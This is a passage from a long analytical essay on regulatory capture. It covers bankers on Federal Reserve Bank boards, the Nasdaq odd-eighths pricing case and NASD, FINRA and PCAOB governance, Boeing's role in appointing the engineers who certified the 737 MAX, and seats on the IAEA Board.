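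Some firms with a director on the board helped shape the lending programmes. The New York Fed consulted General Electric, whose chief executive was a Class B director, when it designed support for the market in commercial paper (short-term corporate debt). General Electric was one of the largest issuers. New York Fed officials said they chose which firms to consult without regard to who sat on the board. That is plausible, but nobody can check whether they would have consulted General Electric if its chief executive had not been a director.

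Two of the most awkward conflicts involved directors who were supposed to represent the public. The chief executive of Lehman Brothers held a Class B seat on the New York Fed's board until shortly before his firm collapsed in 2008. He qualified because the rules did not then count investment banks as banks. Stephen Friedman, who chaired the New York Fed's board, was a Class C director and also a director and shareholder of Goldman Sachs. When Goldman became a bank holding company in September 2008, he no longer met the requirements for his seat. The New York Fed asked the Board of Governors for a waiver, and while he waited, Friedman acquired more Goldman stock through an automatic purchase plan. The Board of Governors granted the waiver in January 2009 without knowing about the new shares, and Friedman resigned in May. Ending banks' right to elect directors would not have prevented his conflict,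 because the Board of Governors had appointed him.

In July 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act, the main US financial reform after the crisis, took away the Class A directors' vote for Reserve Bank president. Until then, banks had elected six of the nine directors who chose the president. They now elect three of the six who vote, so their directors can block a candidate by voting together but can't impose one on the other three. Senator Christopher Dodd had proposed ending the banks' elections altogether.

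GAO discussed two milder changes. Congress could let the Board of Governors appoint the Class B directors, or it could add three more appointed directors to each board, making six appointed and six elected. Several people GAO interviewed objected that the first change would make the regions less independent of Washington. GAO doubted that it would bring in very different people, since Reserve Bank officials would still find the candidates.

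The restrictions at a few Reserve Banks later became general policy. According to the Federal Reserve's *Are the Reserve Banks' boards of directors involved in banking supervision matters?* (2016), no director may receive confidential supervisory information, and Class A directors may not help choose supervisory officers or set their pay.

### What a seat is worth to a bank

Investors seem to expect a seat on a Reserve Bank's board to bring a bank influence or useful information. Adams compared share price movements around each board election with those expected from the movement of the whole market. When a banker joined a board, the bank's shares rose by an extra 0.99% on average. When the new director came from another kind of company, that company's shares fell by 0.57%. The gains were larger for seats in New York and for elections held during the crisis.

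Adams thinks much of the value of a board seat lies in the information it provides. She read the minutes of 263 New York Fed board and committee meetings from January 2007 to mid-2013 and found that bankers were especially likely to attend when staff reported on the financial sector or the economy. She also found that when directors bought shares in their own banks, the market's reaction was about 1.3 percentage points stronger than for purchases the same people made when they were not on a Reserve Bank's board. Investors apparently believed that bankers knew more while they held a seat.

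One purchase shows how hard it is to base an accusation on this pattern. Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, bought 500,000 of its shares on 16 January 2009, the day after a closed session of the New York Fed's board. Adams notes that Dimon didn't attend that session. He had attended a meeting six days before the purchase, but nothing she reports shows that he learned anything there that moved the share price.

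Adams's evidence on leniency is weaker. Banks were less likely to receive a severe penalty from the Federal Reserve while one of their people held a seat. But GAO reports that the Federal Reserve encourages directors of troubled institutions to resign, and may remove them if they don't. A bank heading for a severe penalty would often lose its seat first, which would produce the same pattern without any favouritism. Adams used the fact that some elections are contested to try to separate the effect of holding a seat from the type of bank that wins one. In that analysis, banks with seats received more penalties, but mostly mild ones. She suggests that they took more risks because they expected gentle treatment, though she calls the evidence suggestive.

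*Banking on trust* (2024) compared banks whose managers sat on Reserve Bank boards in 2023 with similar banks whose managers did not, and found limited evidence of a difference in risk.

The share-price result is the strongest of these findings, and Adams reports that other researchers have replicated it. It shows that investors value a seat, perhaps for its prestige as well as for what the director hears, although she found that measures of reputation explained little of the gain. It doesn't show that a Reserve Bank decided anything differently, and Carpenter and Moss would require evidence of that before calling this capture. If the gain comes from early information, other investors lose money when they trade with someone who has it.

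### The chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank

Greg Becker, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank, won a Class A seat in 2018 on the board of the San Francisco Fed, which supervised his bank. Adams writes in ProMarket's *A Directorship at a Federal Reserve Bank Is Good News for Banks* (2023) that the election was contested and Becker beat an executive whose bank had a different federal supervisor.

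In August 2022, examiners at the San Francisco Fed lowered the rating of Silicon Valley Bank, whose chief executive, Becker, sat on the San Francisco Fed's board. American Banker's *SF Fed wanted to boot SVB's Becker from board before failure*, citing a report by the Federal Reserve's inspector general, says that senior officials considered removing him but decided that this would signal to the market that the bank was in trouble. Removing him might also have been illegal, because it could have revealed the bank's rating, which is confidential by law. He left on 10 March 2023, the day regulators closed the bank. Derby's *CEO of failed Silicon Valley Bank no longer a director* (2023) reports that a Federal Reserve spokesperson wouldn't say how he had left. By May, the failure was expected to cost the deposit insurance fund more than $16 billion.

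The inspector general found no actual conflict of interest, only the appearance of one, and gave other reasons for the failure of supervision. Examiners had not adapted as the bank grew, and its transfer to the team for large banks went badly. Examiners identified serious problems in September 2021 but spent almost a year gathering evidence before they lowered the bank's rating. Reluctance to offend a director could also cause such a delay, but the inspector general did not find that Becker's seat had caused this one.

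The case does show a practical difficulty with seating active executives. When a director's bank is failing, the Federal Reserve usually gets him off the board, but in 2022 it couldn't do that without revealing what it knew. The inspector general suggested that banks elect retired executives instead. A retired banker still knows the business but has no current employer whose rating could fall, though she may own stock in her old bank and probably shares its outlook.

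Davidson reported in *Bernie Sanders SVB CEO on regional Fed board overseeing it plans bill* (2023) that Senator Bernie Sanders went further and promised a bill to bar the chief executives of big banks from these boards. A similar bill he introduced with two other senators in 2013 failed.

### How dealers kept prices wide on Nasdaq

Banks share control of the Reserve Banks with a government agency. American stockbrokers had more freedom, because they regulated themselves through the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which also owned the Nasdaq stock market. NASD was a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that an industry funds to make and enforce its rules, usually under a public agency. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversaw NASD.

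Nasdaq dealers, called market makers, each quoted a price at which they would buy a stock and a higher price at which they would sell it. They made their money from the difference, called the spread. At the time, prices moved in steps of an eighth of a dollar, or 12.5 cents.

In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz published a study of quotes in 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks. For 70 of them, dealers almost never used odd eighths, such as $20⅛ or $20⅜. Dealers in comparable stocks on the other main exchanges used the full range. If nobody quotes an odd eighth, the spread between the buying and selling prices can't fall below 25 cents. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and then sold them would therefore lose at least $250 to the dealers, compared with $125 at the smallest possible spread of 12.5 cents. Christie and Schultz found no ordinary economic explanation and suggested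 that the dealers might be tacitly colluding.

Newspapers reported the findings in late May. Almost at once, dealers in Microsoft and several other leading stocks began to quote odd eighths, and spreads in those stocks fell by nearly half. The dealers' costs can't have halved that quickly, so the sudden change was better evidence of collusion than the original study.

The US Justice Department brought an antitrust case against two dozen dealers in 1996. According to the complaint, as described in the Federal Register, a convention required any dealer whose own spread was 75 cents or more to quote in even eighths. A dealer who followed it couldn't undercut the others by a single eighth, so nobody needed to fix the price of any particular stock.

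After investigating NASD itself for 19 months, the SEC concluded in August 1996 that the avoidance of odd eighths "was not the result of natural economic forces". Dealers sometimes harassed others who narrowed the spread, and the SEC found that NASD had known relevant facts since at least the summer of 1990. In June 1992 a senior NASD executive described both the pricing convention and the harassment in a memo, and senior managers discussed these matters the following month. The SEC found that NASD still never conducted a proper inquiry. Richard Ketchum, a senior NASD official who later ran its successor, said that NASD had pressed dealers to narrow their spreads and had known of no suggestion of collusion at the time.

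The Nasdaq case comes closer to Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture than the evidence about the Reserve Banks does. Investors paid too much, dealers worked to keep prices high, and a regulator that knew about the practice did not stop it. It is less certain that dealers' seats on NASD's board were the cause. NASD owned Nasdaq and competed with the New York Stock Exchange for listings, so even a board of outsiders might have hesitated to disclose that prices on its own market were rigged.

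The reforms dealt with both possible causes. NASD moved its regulatory work into a separate subsidiary in 1996. It settled with the SEC without admitting or denying wrongdoing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Comes Down Hard on Parent of Nasdaq*, and agreed to give people from outside the industry at least half the seats on its board. A committee NASD had set up under former senator Warren Rudman had already recommended giving outsiders a majority. The SEC (1996) announced that NASD also had to use professional hearing officers in disciplinary cases and pay for an independent consultant to report on its progress.

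### Who counts as the public at FINRA

In 2007 NASD merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA licenses brokers, writes rules for them and punishes violations. Fees from brokerage firms provide most of its money.

FINRA's *Composition and Qualifications of the Board*, part of its by-laws, reserves ten seats for the industry. Firms elect seven of these governors. Those with 500 or more registered brokers and other staff elect three, the smallest firms, with up to 150, elect three, and medium-sized firms elect one. FINRA appoints people from particular kinds of business, such as investment companies, to the other three seats. The chief executive also has a seat. The board decides how many public governors to have, but they must outnumber the industry's, and the whole board can't exceed 25 members. When every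 industry seat is filled, the board can have 11 to 14 public governors.

A rule that public governors must outnumber industry governors doesn't guarantee that they will be a majority of the board. On a board of 11 public governors, ten industry governors and the chief executive, the public governors would have exactly half the votes. On FINRA's first board, which its by-laws set up for a transitional period, they had 11 of 23 votes because two chief executives also sat on it. FINRA's *Governance* now gives the size of the board as 24. If all ten industry seats are full, that leaves 13 for public governors, a majority, after counting the chief executive's seat.

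Ten industry governors who voted together would then need only three of the other 14 governors to join them. By the formula in the opening section, they would win 84% of the time even if each of the 14 had only a 30% chance of agreeing. But small brokerages and Wall Street firms often want different things, and electing governors by firm size makes a united bloc less likely.

FINRA's board appoints its public governors from candidates recommended by its nominating committee, so industry governors vote on who will restrain them. Governors serve three-year terms, at most two in a row. PIABA, an association of lawyers who represent investors against brokers, argues in its *FINRA Governance Review* that public governors who share the industry's outlook provide only "a veneer of investor protection". It complained that several of the 13 public governors in 2017 had ties to the financial industry,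 and an editorial in the trade newspaper InvestmentNews, *Finra needs to get serious about its pledge to protect investors* (2017), repeated the complaint.

The investors' lawyers have identified a real weakness, since a former brokerage executive can qualify as a public governor and the existing board chooses among those who qualify. But past or indirect ties don't prove that a governor votes with the industry, and the lawyers have their own stake because they earn their living by suing brokers.

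### What the SEC can overrule

The SEC doesn't appoint FINRA's governors, but it must approve most changes to FINRA's rules and by-laws, usually after inviting public comment. For example, when FINRA wanted to change the make-up of the board that ran its arbitration service, the SEC (2010) published the proposal, received one comment and approved it. Since 2010, a proposed rule has counted as approved if the SEC misses its deadline. The SEC can also rewrite FINRA's rules and remove a governor for serious misconduct.

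Brokers can appeal to the SEC against a FINRA penalty, but investors who think FINRA has been too lenient can't appeal. The SEC can still bring its own case against the broker. Its supervision is therefore a better check on harsh or badly written rules than on neglect, which was NASD's failing in the 1990s.

FINRA's critics mostly accuse it of neglect. Kahn collected their complaints in *A FINRA for AI?* (2026), after the head of Google DeepMind proposed a similar body for AI companies. Senator Elizabeth Warren has accused FINRA of favouring the firms that fund it. Whistleblowers say it does little about problem brokers at the largest firms. Brad Bennett, who once ran its enforcement department, says that its fines are too low and that some large firms find it cheaper to pay them occasionally than to obey the rules.

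FINRA also gained the power to label risky firms as "restricted", but it labelled none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises lawyers in securities cases, used public records of customer complaints and past violations to identify at least 13 firms that it thought qualified. Some firms may have avoided the label by dismissing staff, which the rules let them do once, and in that case the threat worked. But the difference between SLCG's count and FINRA's still deserves an explanation.

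FINRA has some points in its favour. It can impose large penalties, and in 2021 it ordered the online broker Robinhood to pay about $70 million, FINRA's largest penalty until then. Because the industry funds it, Congress can't cut its budget. GAO also reported that FINRA bars governors from taking part in cases involving firms they have ties to. According to FINRA, Robinhood's chief legal officer, Dan Gallagher, joined its board in January 2026. Under that rule, he would have to stay out of any case against Robinhood.

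But like the recusal rule on the fishery councils, it still lets governors vote for a budget or policy that makes enforcement more lenient for everybody. FINRA also runs the arbitration system described earlier, in which industry-friendly arbitrators were much more likely to be selected.

Bennett's criticism is the most credible, because he knew the cases and had no obvious reason to disparage his former department. It supports the view that FINRA's fines don't deter the biggest firms. It is harder to tell whether the industry's seats on its board are to blame, since people make the same complaint about government agencies on which no firm has a seat.

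### Auditors who paid for their own oversight

An auditor checks a company's accounts on behalf of investors, but the company pays her. After a series of corporate scandals, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, the profession's main association, set up a Public Oversight Board in 1977. Its five members were mostly public figures from outside the big audit firms. They oversaw a programme in which firms reviewed each other's work but couldn't punish anyone.

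The Public Oversight Board looked more independent on paper than FINRA's board because it had no bloc of industry members. But its money came from audit firms, through the accountants' association. In 2000 the SEC wanted the board to examine whether the big firms were obeying the rules against owning shares in companies they audited, and the association's section for those firms refused to pay for the special reviews. A new charter in 2001 gave the board a firmer claim on its funding. But in January 2002, after the collapse of the energy company Enron had discredited its auditor, Arthur Andersen, the SEC's chairman announced plans for a new oversight body. He had discussed the plans with the big firms but not with the Public Oversight Board, whose members then voted to dissolve it.

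That summer Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms, sets auditing standards and can fine or ban auditors. The SEC appoints its five full-time members for five-year terms, after consulting the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve. The SEC also approves the board's budget and standards. Exactly two members must be current or former certified public accountants. If one of those two chairs the board, she must not have practised as an accountant for at least five years before her appointment. Companies and brokers pay most of the board's costs through a compulsory fee, so audit firms can't stop an investigation by withholding money.

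Two accountants who vote together still need one other member for a majority of the five. The limit is also stricter than FINRA's rule in one respect, because it counts anyone who has ever been a certified public accountant, so a retired auditor can't fill one of the other three seats as a member of the public.

The limit applies only to the board's members, and some of its staff still helped the industry. An inspector who left the PCAOB for the audit firm KPMG in 2015 took confidential information about which audits the board planned to inspect. Others later passed KPMG more. The firm used it to improve the paperwork on those audits before the inspectors arrived, and in 2019 it paid the SEC a $50 million penalty. Jobs at big firms still attracted the PCAOB's staff, even though its leadership was independent of the profession.

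### The PCAOB under new leadership

Congress kept auditors from appointing PCAOB members by giving that power to the SEC, whose leadership usually changes with the presidency. To protect members, it allowed the SEC to dismiss them only for good cause. The Supreme Court struck down that restriction in 2010 because it left the president with too little control, and the SEC can now dismiss members at will. It removed the chair in 2021, early in Joe Biden's presidency. In July 2025, under Donald Trump, SEC chairman Paul Atkins pushed out the next PCAOB chair, Erica Williams.

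That year the House of Representatives also voted, as part of a budget bill, to abolish the PCAOB and move its work into the SEC. The Senate dropped the provision because it didn't meet the special rules for such bills.

On 30 January 2026 the SEC appointed Demetrios Logothetis as chair of the PCAOB, along with three other new members, and kept George Botic, who had been acting chair, as the fifth (Ho, *SEC Names New PCAOB Chairman and Board Members, Marking Leadership Shift*, 2026). Logothetis spent 40 years at the audit firm Ernst & Young (PCAOB, *Demetrios Logothetis*) and retired in 2019, early enough to satisfy the five-year rule. He and Botic are the board's two accountants. Mark Calabria came from the White House budget office and Steven Laughton from the PCAOB's staff. Kyle Hauptman, the other new member, had not taken his seat by mid-February because he was still running the agency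 that regulates credit unions (King & Spalding, *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis and Board Members Calabria and Laughton Sworn In*, 2026).

The new members also took large pay cuts, which Ho called historic in *PCAOB Welcomes New Chair, Board Members Amid Historic Pay Cuts* (2026). Congress had wanted the board to pay enough to attract people who could earn far more at an audit firm or a bank. Lower pay makes it harder to recruit anyone who isn't already rich or planning to work in the industry afterwards.

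Atkins said he expected the new members to take the board "back to basics", in line with his own efforts to reduce burdensome rules (Ho, *SEC Chairman Atkins Expects New PCAOB Members*). Auditors may well welcome lighter rules, but they didn't need to appoint anyone to get them. The board's cap on accountants doesn't prevent this, because a majority of non-accountants can be just as keen on deregulation as the government that picked them. Nor is it necessarily capture, since voters elected a president who had promised less regulation and the SEC chose people who agreed with him.

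The effect on audits will take years to show, because weak audits often come to light only when a company fails. In June, Logothetis said the board had a successful record but had to change over the next three to five years or risk becoming obsolete, according to Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Must Evolve or Risk Becoming Obsolete, Chair Warns* (2026). His term runs to October 2030. Laughton's ends in October 2026, according to JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*, and the SEC will decide whether he stays.

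## Boeing's right to choose the engineers who certify its aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify that an airliner's design is safe before the plane can carry passengers in the United States. Boeing's own employees do most of the checking on the FAA's behalf. The power to appoint them passed from the FAA to Boeing while their task stayed the same, so their history helps to show what an appointment right does, even though they don't sit on a board or cast votes.

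### From the FAA's appointees to Boeing's

A manufacturer must show that its design meets the safety rules, and the FAA must find that it does. The law lets the FAA delegate that finding to qualified people outside the agency, which the FAA has done for more than 50 years. A delegate examines designs, carries out inspections and tests, and decides whether the aircraft complies. If she refuses to sign, the company can't get its certificate until it fixes the problem or changes her mind. Requiring her signature favours caution, but it also gives the company a strong reason to press her.

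The FAA used to appoint each delegate itself. Some delegates worked for the manufacturer and others were independent consultants, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). An FAA official oversaw each delegate's work and dealt with her regularly. The manufacturer or client paid her, so she already had a conflict of interest, but she owed her appointment to the FAA.

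In 2005 the FAA issued a rule creating the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which took full effect in 2009. Under an ODA, the FAA authorises a company, and an experienced company can then appoint individual delegates with little FAA involvement. Boeing came to choose and manage about 1,500 delegates. The FAA expected many existing delegates to give up their personal appointments and join the company units, so in many cases the same engineers kept doing the same work but were appointed by the company instead of the FAA.

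The rule also put Boeing managers and senior advisers between the delegates and the FAA's specialists, partly to reduce the number of questions FAA staff had to answer.

Under both systems the FAA could remove a delegate who did the job badly, but it seldom did. Even when the FAA chose the delegates itself, it did not always get good ones. It began to worry about one engineer's work in 1997 but did not end his appointment until January 2001. Another of its appointees, who tested pilots, gave candidates the answers.

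Congress changed the system again in 2020, and the table includes the result.

| | Before the ODA | Under Boeing's ODA | For delegates chosen since January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the delegate? | The FAA | Boeing | Boeing, but the FAA must approve |
| Who supervises her delegated work? | An FAA official | Boeing's ODA managers, under an FAA office | Boeing's ODA managers, under an FAA office |
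| Who pays her? | The manufacturer or another client | Boeing | Boeing |
| Who can end her appointment? | The FAA | Boeing or the FAA | Boeing or the FAA |

### What Boeing's delegates knew about the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX was a new version of an aircraft that the FAA had first certified in 1967. Its larger engines affected its stability in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one of the two sensors that measure the angle at which the wings meet the air. In October 2018 a faulty reading activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and in March 2019 the same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa. Both aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

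The House committee's Democratic staff investigated for 18 months. Republicans on the committee called the resulting report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*, but much of the report's evidence comes from Boeing's internal documents. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, a less political source, supported the report's main criticism of the ODA, concluding in February 2021 that the structure of Boeing's ODA did not ensure that the delegates were independent enough.

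The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure described several occasions on which delegates knew something important but did not tell the FAA. In 2016 one delegate questioned whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly. Boeing reviewed the concern, decided that the design broke no requirement and made minor adjustments. Colleagues largely dismissed another delegate's question about what would happen if the sensor gave MCAS false data. Both aircraft crashed because MCAS activated repeatedly on false data.

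Several delegates also knew about a simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, compared with the four seconds assumed in federal guidance. The pilot judged the outcome "catastrophic". No rule specifically required the delegates to report the result to the FAA, and they didn't. In 2017 a delegate learned that a warning light meant to show when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the MAX fleet, and nobody told the FAA about that either.

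In these cases the delegates knew about the problems, and two of them objected inside Boeing, but their objections did not leave the company. Under the older system, each would have spoken regularly with an FAA official, but might not have mentioned the problem.

A delegate's decision in 2013 looks more like loyalty to Boeing. The company worried that calling MCAS a new function would lead to closer scrutiny and more pilot training. The delegate approved a plan to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system called speed trim. Boeing told the committee in 2020 that the people at the meeting had only agreed to keep using the name MCAS. The committee replied that the meeting record showed they would use that name internally and describe MCAS externally as an addition to speed trim.

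Boeing also counted on its delegates when it sought an exception from a newer rule on cockpit warnings. In a presentation on how to persuade the FAA that compliance would cost too much, the company listed the delegates among those whose "buy-in" the project needed. The FAA granted the exception. Some experts think the more modern warning system might have reduced the pilots' confusion in the two crashes.

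### The survey on undue pressure

The FAA had reason to doubt the delegates' independence before it certified the MAX. By 2015 it had 13 enforcement investigations open against Boeing, and according to the House committee, these showed that some employees who were supposed to represent the FAA had represented Boeing instead. In a settlement that took effect in January 2016, Boeing paid $12 million and agreed that the two most senior people in its ODA would not advocate for the company.

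That November, Boeing surveyed its delegates, and more than 520 took part. Of those who replied, 39% reported undue pressure, and four-fifths of that group had experienced it more than once. About 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The causes they gave included heavy workloads, tight schedules and confusion from serving as both a delegate and a Boeing technical expert. The committee learned of the survey from a whistleblower.

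At a 2019 hearing, Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, pointed out that 97% of those surveyed understood how to report pressure. But a delegate can know the procedure and still be afraid to use it. John Hamilton, the chief engineer, said that Boeing trained managers how to treat delegates and that the FAA had audited its response.

The survey is good evidence that pressure was common, but weaker evidence about who should appoint delegates. Only about a third of Boeing's delegates took part, and they may not have been typical. The committee also describes the 39% both as people who had experienced undue pressure and as people who had perceived potential undue pressure. The biggest problem is that there is no similar survey from the years when the FAA chose the delegates, so nobody can tell whether the pressure grew after Boeing began choosing them. Most of the causes of the pressure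 would have affected Boeing employees no matter who had appointed them.

One engineer who served under both systems told The Seattle Times that delegates used to know they would lose their livelihood if they stopped deciding as the FAA would, and that this check had gone. This is one person's recollection, though it fits the incentives, because engineers appointed by the FAA had something to lose by disappointing it.

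### Other causes of the failure

Boeing would probably have built MCAS much as it did whoever appointed the delegates. It was racing to compete with Airbus's A320neo, and it wanted to keep costs down and avoid extra pilot training. In 2018 Ed Pierson, a manager at the factory that assembled the MAX, urged Boeing to halt production because employees were tired and under too much schedule pressure, but Boeing kept the line running. The committee found no evidence that the production problems he identified contributed to either crash, but his account shows that schedule pressure also affected employees who had no role in the ODA.

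Some of the missing information was inside the FAA. Boeing redesigned MCAS in March 2016 to give it more power over the aircraft, and failed to notify the FAA office that oversaw the company. FAA test pilots in Seattle knew about the change because it affected their flights, but they didn't tell their colleagues. The FAA group that managed training requirements didn't know the system had changed when it let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. Either a delegate who could report directly to the FAA or the FAA's own test pilots might have informed the other groups.

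The FAA also had too few people to check the delegates' work. An international team of aviation authorities found that the FAA's Boeing office had 24 engineers, only six of them senior, to oversee roughly 1,500 delegates, or more than 60 delegates per engineer. These engineers also did certification work of their own.

Despite this, the FAA delegated more of the MAX's certification over time, going from 28 of 87 tasks in 2013 to 79 of 91 by November 2016. The international team found that these included safety documents for MCAS that the FAA had at first kept for itself. The ODA was supposed to let Boeing handle familiar, low-risk designs while the FAA concentrated on new or dangerous ones. The FAA decided how much to delegate, and it could have made the same mistake with delegates it had appointed.

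Boeing could also influence the FAA's own staff, whom it did not appoint. The committee found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own specialists over rudder-cable protection on the MAX and lightning protection on the 787. In a survey of the FAA's safety staff between October 2019 and February 2020, 56% of respondents in the aircraft certification service said that outside pressure interfered with safety decisions, though only a quarter of the safety staff replied.

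The certification rules were also poor. The Department of Transportation OIG found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process for certifying the MAX, but that the FAA's guidance did not adequately address new technology in old designs. The FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Even an independent delegate who checked only what the rules required could have approved the aircraft.

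The evidence from Boeing is strongest on how an appointment can affect what other people hear. The survey also points to fears about careers, but Boeing would have had power over its employees' careers even without the right to choose delegates. The committee's examples don't show that Boeing chose engineers for their compliance. The 2005 rule did its clearest damage by putting managers between the delegates and the FAA, which the FAA could have avoided while still letting Boeing choose the delegates.

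The House committee called the FAA's failure "regulatory capture". The committee's case is better than most, because Boeing's internal documents provide the evidence of intent that Carpenter and Moss ask for. But the documents show only that Boeing tried to limit what the FAA would examine, not that it won the power to appoint delegates for that purpose.

### The industry's case for delegation

The people who designed a new aircraft know the most about it. According to *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, an article on the travel blog View from the Wing, the FAA has about 400 certification engineers, while Boeing has at least 40,000 engineers. The article gives no source for these numbers, but the FAA clearly can't repeat all of Boeing's work. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft. Aviation authorities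 in other countries also delegate, for the same reasons.

Defenders can also point to the safety record. In August 2018 the FAA reported that deaths per 100 million passengers in American commercial aviation had fallen by 95% over 20 years. From 2010 to 2018 US airlines had one passenger death. If delegation were as dangerous as its critics claim, one would expect more accidents.

This is a strong defence of delegation in general but a weaker one of the ODA. The 20 years include the period when the FAA appointed delegates itself, and better pilot training or air traffic control may account for much of the improvement. The figures cover American airlines, so they leave out both MAX crashes, which happened abroad. Boeing also developed the 787 under the ODA, and regulators grounded it for three and a half months in 2013 after batteries caught fire on two aircraft. The National Transportation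 Safety Board, which investigates accidents, found that Boeing's safety assessment had overlooked the worst effects of a battery fire and that the FAA had not noticed.

The need for expertise doesn't by itself justify letting Boeing appoint the engineers, because the FAA had access to them under the older system, when it chose them itself. The change was a convenience for the FAA, which no longer had to select and deal with each delegate and could in theory spend the time on the riskiest parts of a design. Unions representing FAA staff doubted that this would happen. In a report sent to the agency in February 2017, a month before it certified the MAX, they warned that audits after certification were unlikely to catch unsafe designs. They also thought it contrary to human nature to expect a company with so much money at stake always to judge its own products correctly.

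The unions had an interest in keeping work inside the FAA, but their prediction about later audits was right in the case of the MAX. The FAA came to understand MCAS only after an aircraft had crashed.

### The 2020 Act and the expert panel

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation and the ODA but in effect reduced Boeing's right to appoint delegates to a right to nominate them. Manufacturers still select their new delegates, but since January 2022 the FAA has had to approve each one before they begin delegated work, and it can later withdraw its approval.

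The FAA can use this power to reject someone who lacks the right qualifications or has a poor record. An engineer who is competent but reluctant to challenge her managers is harder to identify, because nothing in an application reveals that reluctance. Boeing also still decides which engineers to put forward to the FAA.

Other parts of the Act deal with problems that a better appointment procedure would not have solved:

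- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about systems that can operate flight controls without a command from the pilots, as MCAS did.
- The FAA may not delegate its findings on a critical design feature until it has checked the company's assumptions about how pilots will behave.
- Delegates and FAA staff may talk to each other directly, and the company can't forbid it.
- A supervisor at an airliner manufacturer who harasses or threatens a delegate to influence her work breaks the law and can face a civil penalty.

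The Act also required a panel of experts to review the safety culture and delegation systems of companies that make airliners. In its February 2024 report on Boeing, the panel found that the company had reorganised the management of its delegates and had reduced the opportunities to interfere with or retaliate against them. But some opportunities remained, particularly through salaries and the rankings that determine whom the company furloughs first. The panel also found a disconnect between senior managers and other employees over safety, and it heard doubts about whether people could report concerns without reprisals.

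Those findings show the limits of FAA approval. The FAA can stop Boeing from appointing an unsuitable engineer, but Boeing then sets her pay and decides whether she keeps her job. A ban on threats doesn't help much if a manager can give her a smaller pay rise instead, because she would have to prove why he did it. Congress could have made the delegates public employees, or had the FAA pay them from a levy on manufacturers, but either change would have made it harder to use engineers who also work on the design.

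### Boeing's delegated powers in 2026

Boeing never lost its ODA. After the crashes, the FAA took back one delegated task, which was to do the final check that each newly built aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly, and then issue its airworthiness certificate. Boeing lost this task for the MAX in 2019 and, because of production defects, for the 787 in 2022.

In August 2023, FAA officials tried to return the task to Boeing. According to View from the Wing, the inspector general later found that they had used no objective criteria and had relied on only three inspections for the 787. After a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight in January 2024, the FAA kept the task for longer.

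In May 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's ODA for three years. From September, Boeing and the FAA issued airworthiness certificates in alternate weeks. The FAA (2026) announced in July that over eight months it had seen comparable production quality whichever issued the certificates. On 20 July it returned the whole task to Boeing for both models and said it would continue its own inspections and audits.

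Alternating the weeks was a sensible test because the aircraft came from the same factories and mainly the inspector changed. But it was easy for Boeing to pass, because its delegates knew that the FAA was comparing their work with its own, and they may be less careful once the comparison ends. The test also concerned whether finished aircraft matched an approved design, whereas the MAX crashed because of the design itself. It therefore offers little evidence about whether a delegate would now delay a new model that was behind schedule.

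The 2026 decision doesn't let Boeing approve new designs, such as the MAX 7 and MAX 10, on its own. The FAA describes the ODA unit as an independent group within the company. Two of the inspector general's 14 recommendations from 2021 were still open in mid-2026, including one that the FAA update its rule on adding new technology to existing aircraft models.

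## Reserved seats in nuclear and embryo oversight

Aviation regulators rely on engineers who work for the manufacturer because few other people know its aircraft well enough. Governments had the same trouble finding outside experts when they set up boards to oversee nuclear technology and, in Britain, research on human embryos. Both boards give seats to users of the technology. Most of the users on the nuclear board are states that keep their seats year after year, whereas a minister chooses every doctor and scientist on the embryo board, who must by law be a minority.

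### How the IAEA fills its board

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes civilian nuclear energy and checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. All its member states meet once a year in a General Conference, but a Board of Governors makes most of the important decisions. The Board's members are 35 states, and each sends a governor, usually an ambassador, whom it pays, instructs and can replace at will.

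Article VI of the agency's Statute provides for two kinds of Board seat. Every year the outgoing Board designates the ten states most advanced in nuclear technology, judged partly on their production of uranium and other raw nuclear material. The Statute divides the world into eight areas, and if an area has none of the ten, the Board also designates the most advanced state there. These designations fill 13 seats. The General Conference elects the other 22 members for two-year terms, and they can't serve two terms in a row.

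The founders reserved seats because they expected the agency to depend on a few countries. President Eisenhower had proposed in 1953 that it allocate nuclear material for peaceful purposes, which countries would have to supply. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026), a history of the Board's composition, describes a 1955 American draft that would have given ten of 16 seats to the main contributors of material and technical help. Belgium, then a major uranium producer, claimed representation for producers "as a right", arguing that there would be no agency without them. India's delegate warned that a board dominated by a few industrial countries would create a colonial situation in the atomic age.

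The twelve countries negotiating the draft settled on 23 seats, 13 of them designated. India received a designated seat as the most advanced state in South Asia. By 1969 its delegate was endorsing the idea that the most advanced states should take part continuously.

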